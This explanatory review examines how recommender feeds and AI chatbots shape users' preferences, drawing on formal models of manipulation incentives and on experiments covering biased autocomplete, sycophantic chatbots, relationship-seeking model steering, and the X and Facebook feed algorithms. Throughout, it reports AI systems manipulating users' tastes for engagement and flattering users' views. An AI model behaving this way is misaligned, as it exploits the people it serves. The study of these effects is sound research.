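On the real-time objective, retraining Ana scores 3 + 99 × 9 = 894, so the feed retrains her. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement in effect pursue this objective. They also prove that, when there are two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's average score afterward can be higher than the best average without it. Ana's case meets this condition because her average is 9 after retraining and 7 without it.

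The final objective favours retraining slightly more, by 900 to 700, because it scores even the first evening by the preferences she has at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training assistants on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it, so the answer may have influenced the rating.

Under the initial objective, retraining scores only 300, so the feed doesn't retrain Ana. But a system that pursued this objective would also keep the student on clips, because her numbers are the same as Ana's with the two activities swapped. If a company installed the system after another feed had retrained Ana, it would treat her new preference for clips as her initial one. Keeping her on clips would score 900 and returning her to articles 400, so the system would steer her back to clips whenever she began to drift away from them.

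The initial objective doesn't even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. A system that serves this ambition will urge him on until he becomes a poet, but he then finds he hates it. The system should still keep him writing, according to the preferences he started with.

Pettigrew's weights would allow a compromise between the initial and final objectives, but someone would still have to set them.

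Planning further ahead removes some incentives for bad influence and creates others. Under the myopic objective, a feed plans only one evening ahead, so it has no incentive to give up 4 tonight for later gains. But it keeps serving clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and leaves users disillusioned. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

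ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits an action only if the result ranks at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Retraining Ana fails because it scores 300 under her old preferences, against 700 for inaction, and the literature course fails for the same reason. The rule also allows preferences the person will probably never have to block an action. If a feed could turn Ana into someone who hated being well informed, that possibility could prevent it from showing her the news. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and add that if no action passes, perhaps nobody should build the system.

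It is also unclear what would count as inaction for a feed, which has to put something at the top of the screen. Carroll and colleagues assume that a "no-operation" action exists but acknowledge that it can be hard to define in practice.

Their most important point for Ana's case is that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right objective. If we keep Bob's numbers but change the story behind them, the same influence can seem welcome. Ana's case and the student's also share the same numbers, so no objective based only on those numbers can forbid the feed and permit the course.

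### Removing the incentive

Some researchers leave the system free to affect people's preferences but try to ensure that it gets no extra reward for doing so. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. If that model always values clips at 3 and articles at 7, changing Ana's tastes doesn't increase the feed's reward. The diagram then has no path that runs through her changed tastes to the reward.

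For this to work, the model has to predict what the original Ana would click, leaving out the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered only that post. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions this remedy, because whether the recommender still steers people depends on how the engineers obtained the user model. For instance, if they trained it on people who had already watched clips for weeks, it might predict that a run of clips leads to more clicks, and the feed could again gain by producing that run. A permanently fixed model also shares the initial objective's lock-in problem.

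Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method trains the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

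The paper illustrates this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary system pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The proposed system plans as if the person will stay where he is, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A feed built this way would plan each evening as if Ana's tastes would stay as they were that evening. It would have no reason to change her tastes, but if she came to love clips because her sister did, it would start to serve them, which avoids the lock-in of a permanently fixed model.

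This method still needs someone to specify a baseline for how the delicate part would develop without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options: simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part fixed. They also show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot in general measure the effects the method relies on, so engineers have to add assumptions.

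In their simulation of content recommendation, all three options slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so an accurate recommender strengthened their tastes even though it had no incentive to. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so a random feed doesn't accurately represent the absence of influence. The method makes people safe only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that stability is hard to prove.

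The remedy therefore addresses the complaint that the feed used Ana's tastes as a means to higher engagement. It may not help her if she objects to where she ended up, because she could still arrive at 9 and 4 as a side effect.

### Preferences about being changed

Ashton and Franklin object to all these remedies because some users welcome having their tastes changed. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a system that never shifted anyone's tastes would not help with that. They conclude that a recommender has to learn meta-preferences, and that causal analysis cannot replace this.

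They distinguish several kinds of meta-preference. A person may like something and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. She may want her tastes to develop in some direction. She may also care how they change, and be happy for experience to change them but not for a company to do so deliberately. These distinctions could separate the student's case from Ana's without using the numbers. A student who enrols because she wants to enjoy longer books has a meta-preference that the course satisfies, while Ana may have one that the feed frustrates.

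Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender which could predict how an item would change a user should ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. But a single item changes hardly anyone, and permission for each item separately would not amount to permission for a year of them. A useful request would describe the likely effect of the whole sequence, and would be only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could first try to change the user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, and then get her permission without deceiving her. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could change them.

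### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* contains a more exact proposal. Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence people, but only up to a limit. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ a baseline policy, θₜ the user's preferences at time *t*, and *d* a measure of distance. The divergence at time *t* is the distance between the preferences she can be expected to have under the two policies:

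Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

The system has to meet two conditions:

- Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, where the sum runs over the whole period and *B* is the total budget.
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every time *t*.

Suppose the baseline would leave Ana at 7 for articles and 3 for clips, and we measure distance by adding up the changes in her two ratings. After retraining, she is 3 + 6 = 9 away from the baseline. Each further evening she stays there adds another 9 to the total, so a budget of 100 runs out after eleven evenings. A lasting change therefore uses much more of the budget than a brief craze. This seems right if the concern is influence that persists.

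The formula has two flaws. The second condition limits how far Ana may ever be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ_max at 5, no feed that met the condition could bring her to her new tastes, even over twenty years. To limit speed, the condition would have to apply to the change in Δ from one step to the next. The formula also compares only averages, so a feed that was equally likely to raise Ana's rating of clips by 3 or lower it by 3 would have a divergence of zero, although it was certain to change her.

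The measure also doesn't account for the direction of change. The literature course moves the student by 9 as well, so it uses up the budget just as fast. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. With that baseline, a course uses none of the budget if it changes students as much as a tutor would, but only because whoever chose the baseline had already decided that tutors' influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because the system may need to change those preferences.

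Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the proposal. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back with her final preferences, not reject what happened. Ana at 9 would pass that test easily, so the budget has to provide most of her protection.

### When a system holds people still

Most of these models are about systems that change people too much. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that keep people from changing. Each simulated user has values *V*, and her assistant has a model *M* of them, which it updates at a rate λ:

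*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*)

The assistant pulls the user's values, *V*, towards its model, *M*, with strength α. Experience pulls them with strength *w* towards *E*, the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. At each step, her values change by α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*), plus random variation and a pull towards her friends.

If we leave out the friends and the randomness, and let her circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, these equations imply that she settles at a distance of

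(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

behind them. Without an assistant the distance is *v*/*w*. With a pull of 0.2 and an update rate of 0.05, it is five times as large. The assistant has no incentive to hold her back. It is faithful to an out-of-date picture of her, and she moves towards the picture. In the model she also goes on trusting it, because her use of it depends on how well it matches her and not on how well her values suit her situation. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants which adapt more would reduce this risk.

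A user in this position has a simpler complaint than Ana does, because she would have been better off without the system, like the teenager whose feed kept him from developing a taste for long books. The ordinary definition therefore counts her as harmed. But this result depends on the model's assumptions that certain values are best for her and that her welfare depends on how close she is to them. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not prescribing ethics and that resisting one's society can be morally necessary.

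*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a similar loop for beliefs. Language models learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from the result. The hypothesis is that a population in this loop will eventually converge on false beliefs. False beliefs are easier to criticise than new tastes because people can check them against the facts.

In many models of preference shaping, users absorb whatever they are shown. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations and who use the platform less as their opinions drift from where they began. If many real users behave this way, simulations with passive users overstate how much a feed can change people's opinions. But users have to notice the drift to resist it, and Ana did not notice hers.

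## Controlled experiments with volunteers

Simulated users change only in the ways their programmers chose. Researchers can test whether real people change by randomly assigning volunteers to different systems and comparing the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the others. If the volunteers were readers like Ana, the control group would give an estimate of the 7 and 3 she would have kept without the feed. That estimate would be an average, so it could not show what Ana's own preferences would have been. It also could not settle whether her old preferences or her new ones should count.

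Many trials also measure beliefs, behaviour or answers to a questionnaire, and not preferences.

### Changes that people fail to notice

Psychologists had reasons to be careful with questionnaires long before AI assistants existed. In the first "choice blindness" experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. They handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had turned down.

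*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports a similar experiment on moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies such as government surveillance of email. When the participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come off it, leaving two of the statements with the opposite meaning. Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. They often argued fluently for a view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

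Weak opinions do not fully explain this. Even when participants had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral views did no better than anyone else.

The experiment measured stated attitudes over a few minutes, and everyone in it saw reversed statements. It is not evidence of lasting change, because someone who defends an altered answer may still have the same values as before. But the result makes it more plausible that Ana's tastes could drift without her noticing, and it is a reason to be cautious about her memory of what she used to like.

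Recommenders can also influence the ratings they learn from. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the predictions a recommender had shown them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The measure was a stated preference, taken within a single session. The predictions may have changed how much participants enjoyed the programmes, or participants may have been unsure what rating to give and relied on the prediction. If Ana's feed predicted that she would rate a clip 9, the prediction might be part of the reason she gave it a 9.

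### Writing assistants with opinions

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

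People may have written what they did simply because accepting a suggested sentence takes less effort than composing one. The opinions they stated afterwards are better evidence that their beliefs changed, although people may also adjust their stated opinions to match something they have just written.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants moved towards the assistant's position both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half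 a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It adds that the shift appeared even when people did not accept the suggested text, that most of them noticed neither the bias nor their own change, and that warnings made little difference.

Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, which is a large change for one writing task. Participants took the survey right after the task, so it cannot show how long the change lasted. The survey also doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in values, and only a change in values resembles Ana's. Someone might turn against the death penalty because she now thinks it fails to deter crime, which is a change in belief, or because she has come to care more about the risk of executing an innocent person, which is a change in values.

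People often keep their own judgement when a system disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed participants sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Participants then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, they switched in about 33% of the cases where the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the algorithm still made them more biased. Discounting an adviser's opinion protects people only partly if the adviser always errs in the same direction. However, this experiment measured perception, and people may be more or less stubborn about their tastes.

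### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

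In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, without knowing that an online forum had already decided it against them. They read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a chatbot. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

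The table gives the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
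| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The top row measures a belief, and the second row measures an intention. Cheng and colleagues analysed something closer to behaviour, the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, although nobody sent them. Of the participants who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

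Warm, human-sounding replies influenced participants' judgements no more than machine-like ones did. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling the adviser as an AI would therefore probably not protect users.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group, so the difference between the two groups could come from approval making people more sure of themselves or from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to stand firm.

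In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), described in Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Those who used the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and depth of engagement.

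Each participant had only one conversation, and Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone later made a better decision. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. But the result makes the live-chat findings more relevant to ordinary use, because it suggests that a default chatbot is closer to the approving version than to the disapproving one.

Harm from a flattering chatbot is easier to explain than the harm to Ana. Suppose a user wants to keep a friend and asks for advice after a quarrel. The chatbot convinces her that she did nothing wrong, so she never apologises and the friendship ends. She has lost something she wanted all along. The chatbot changed her beliefs, but perhaps not her preferences. It pleased her by agreeing with her, which she already liked, so her wish to return to it is no evidence that it gave her a new preference.

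### Does AI make people's choices more conventional?

Sandra Matz, a professor at Columbia Business School, told CBS News in June 2026 that AI "homogenizes decisions" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). According to the school, the finding shows that people who rely on AI agents make decisions that are more like other people's and less varied over time. The claim is based on *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), which compares choices made by AI agents with choices made by people. The study did not test whether people's tastes changed after they used an agent.

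The first part used old records from 1,000 Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the user already followed, and Matz and colleagues compared its picks with random picks from the same pairs. GPT-4o's picks were more popular on average, by 0.21 standard deviations when it had no information about the user and by 0.08 when it had a description of the user.

In the second part, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. AI agents then chose from the same catalogues on their behalf. An agent with no information about the person picked items that were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than the person's own choices, but also more varied. An agent with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations picked items that were 0.74 standard deviations less popular than the person's own. These covered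 as wide a range of topics as the person's choices but were slightly less varied on a second measure. So whether agents are more conventional than people depends on what information the agents have about them.

Matz and colleagues also varied the order in which participants saw the items, which could have influenced their own choices. The order was random, chosen by ChatGPT, or personalised by ChatGPT. It made almost no difference to how unusual or varied the participants' choices were. The only exception was a small difference in how unusual the choices were between the random and personalised orders.

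This null result is directly relevant to feeds, because a feed mostly orders items. However, participants could browse all 150 items before deciding, whereas Ana sees a tiny part of her feed's catalogue. They also chose in one sitting, and a taste may take months to form. The experiment is good evidence that order alone has little effect when people can easily see all the options. People who let agents choose for them for years might come to like what the agents picked, but testing this would require a trial that measured their tastes before and after.

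### Four weeks with a chatbot

It takes more than one session to show whether people grow attached to a system. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

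Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people who used a chatbot with either voice than among those who used text, after adjusting for how long people used it. Dependence was lower by an estimated 0.07 with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but they were also slightly less dependent.

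Adjusting for time spent complicates these comparisons. People spent about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and just over four with text, so the voice seems to have led people to talk for longer. If longer use increases dependence, adjusting for it removes part of the voice's effect.

Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less time with other people and more dependence. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the association may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly across all the groups over the month. Because everyone had a chatbot, the study can't rule out other causes, such as the holidays or the time of year.

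The trial gives little evidence that a few minutes a day with a general assistant makes people dependent on it. The average participant scored about 1.5 out of 5 for dependence after the first week. There is even less evidence from the trial that these conversations cure loneliness.

### Wanting and liking

When Ana opens the feed every evening, she may be enjoying it or she may only feel drawn to it. Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure an experience gives and "wanting" for the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can go on wanting something they like less and less.

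Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They first found a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. Adding this pattern while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. They set the strength by multiplying the pattern by a number, λ. At λ = 1 the model was at its most relationship-seeking, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual.

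The researchers assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to be representative of the British population, to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

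The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with people who used a cold one (λ below 0). The first six measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Steady |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with warmer models |
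| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with warmer models |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | No trend reported |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured before and after the month |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference | Measured before and after the month |

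People came to like the warm models less but felt sadder at parting from them. Those who had talked to a warm model for a month also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship later, after allowing for their intentions at the start. Among people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. Of the measures in these trials, this intention comes closest to capturing preference shaping, because repeated use of a product changed how much people wanted that kind of product.

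Part of the 5.8 points may come from cold models putting people off. The effect was largest at a moderate strength, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version was less appealing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like their model at about λ = 0.28, which is not far from the strength that had the largest effect.

The measures of wanting are open to question. Sadness at the end of a conversation might be ordinary fondness, and most of its rise came in the final week, when participants knew they would soon lose the model. Kirk and colleagues also tried a behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye. Of all participants, 44% did so, but those with warm models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones. One reason is that many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 16% of those people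 felt worse afterwards. Goodbyes were about twice as common after a month as after a single conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the model by 8.6 points compared with debates about government policy. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that personal topics reduced dependence, but their comparison group could talk about anything, including personal problems. The two trials also measured different outcomes, since relying on a chatbot's advice is milder than feeling that one needs it. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial, even though participants noticed whether the model had it.

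### Why wanting without liking would matter

Suppose the feed had made Ana choose clips every evening, but she still got only 3 points of enjoyment from them and would still have got 7 from articles. She would be losing 4 points an evening by the standard of what she enjoys now, which is an ordinary case of harm.

The feed made her want clips, so it can satisfy that want without doing anything else for her. It has not improved her enjoyment or wellbeing, and if those decline, the company cannot answer her complaint by saying that she wants clips and gets them. Even if her enjoyment and wellbeing stayed level, a stronger want could make her lose time or money, or distress her, whenever the service was down. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires might still count her as better off, but it would also count Parfit's addict as better off.

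The results from Kirk and colleagues fit this pattern only in part. Ratings of how engaging the warm models were fell by about 3 points over the month, so on the temporal account of harm, which compares people with their own first sessions, their enjoyment had declined. But they still rated the warm models 4 points higher than other people rated the cold ones. If a cold model is the baseline for the counterfactual account, they were still enjoying the conversations more than they would have otherwise.

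The volunteers' wellbeing did not decline. The estimated effect of a warm model on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations on either side, so a large effect in either direction over the month is unlikely. Five or ten minutes of use a day is too little to take much time from sleep or friends. People who spend hours a day with a companion app might lose more, but a trial that assigned people to do that would be hard to justify.

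The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, but the policy group was better off than both. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of conversations that would have helped more. On the counterfactual account, missing a benefit in this way can still be a harm, as in the golf clubs example.

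Averages can also hide people who respond differently. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% came to want the model more while liking it less. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one. When people also discussed emotional topics, as users of companion apps do, it was about one more for every 11. The sorting included everyone in the trial, even people whose ratings barely moved, so 23% probably overestimates how many were becoming dependent.

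The largest group, at 45%, came to like the model more and want it more over the month. These people are the most like Ana, whose feed gave her a new taste and then satisfied it. Measuring wanting and liking separately shows no loss for them, because both went up. Whether the change was good for them depends on what else happened in their lives, and on whether an increase in liking counts as a benefit when the system caused it.

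## Experiments and audits on deployed platforms

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, but many people have used the same feed for years. To learn what a commercial feed does to its users, researchers have to study services that companies control. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, notes that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Some researchers have worked without it by using settings the platform already offers, rearranging posts with browser extensions, running bots or building a copy of the site.

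Most of this research concerns politics. Political opinions mix values with beliefs about facts, so they are only a rough guide to a taste in evening entertainment like Ana's.

### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Andy Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They switched a sample of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil.

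Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* recounts two related experiments in which researchers reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and attitudes did not change in those either.

These results count against the idea that a feed's algorithm maintains people's opinions from day to day, but they don't rule out that it helped form those opinions. If Ana's feed stopped ranking clips first for a few weeks, she might still love clips, and an experiment comparing her with users whose feeds hadn't changed would find no difference.

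### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when users of X, formerly Twitter, switch to or from its algorithmic feed. In 2023, X let users choose between that feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm off for some and on for others. The main results come from the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

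| | Chronological before and during | Switched on | Algorithmic before and during | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
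| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none of the differences between the last two are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news, they found that switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The second comparison included about three times as many people as the first, so a small sample does not explain this result. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the whole effect, the experiment would very probably have detected it.

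Users who had just switched the algorithm on ended up much like those who had been on it all along. On Zelensky, for example, the figures are 40.9% and 41.0%. This would be expected if the algorithm had already moved the long-standing users. But nobody randomly assigned people to their original feeds, so the resemblance could have other causes.

Some of these outcomes are preferences in the strict sense, because the survey asked people to rank policy areas by priority, although new beliefs could also have changed the rankings. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the opposing party changed. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

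Life satisfaction didn't detectably change either. Like Ana, the people who switched the algorithm on were no less content after their rankings moved. The experiment therefore shows no sign of harm if we measure it by satisfaction. But by September some of them wanted policies they would once have ranked lower, which is a sign of harm if we measure it by the priorities they held in July.

### The accounts people go on following

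Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow, including more from conservative activists. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow such activists. Users who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so their feeds still contained much of what the algorithm had led them to.

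To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in each group saw, or would have seen, at the end. For those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher, so switching back to the chronological setting would not have restored their old feed.

People may keep following an account because they have come to value it or because they never get round to unfollowing it, so this kind of persistence need not reflect their tastes. If Ana had subscribed to fifty clip channels while the feed was retraining her, resetting the feed's ranking would leave her subscribed to all fifty. Whether she could turn back, as Ammann asks, would then depend on what the system had left in her account as well as on how it had changed what she wanted.

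The asymmetry might also have arisen because the two groups differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, so everyone on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. These users were somewhat older and better educated than the others, and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not match on traits they had not measured, and they concede that people with a strong desire for control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one. The evidence on the content of the final feeds is also limited, because it comes from only the 599 people who installed a browser extension for the last survey.

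Republicans and independents appear to account for the shift, while Democrats' views barely moved. However, the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. An algorithm that promoted different content, or the same algorithm under another owner, could have had different effects.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the feed. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail.

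In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days with a browser extension installed. As each person's feed loaded, a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension only observed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each treatment had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

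On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers compare each change to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it would not be unusual for Ana to miss the change in her tastes.

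The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by 23%, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding hostile posts may therefore change feelings more than removing them can reverse, which would fit the pattern Gauthier and colleagues found. This is uncertain because the margins of error are so wide that both effects could be close to zero.

Short surveys inside the feed also asked about mood. People shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness out of 100, and people shown more reported similar increases in both. By the final survey, the difference in mood had disappeared. A hedonist can count anger while scrolling as a harm without choosing between a person's old and new preferences. Participants did not visit X measurably more or less, and their rates of reposting and liking did not clearly change, so a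 company that tracked only those figures would have missed the effect on mood.

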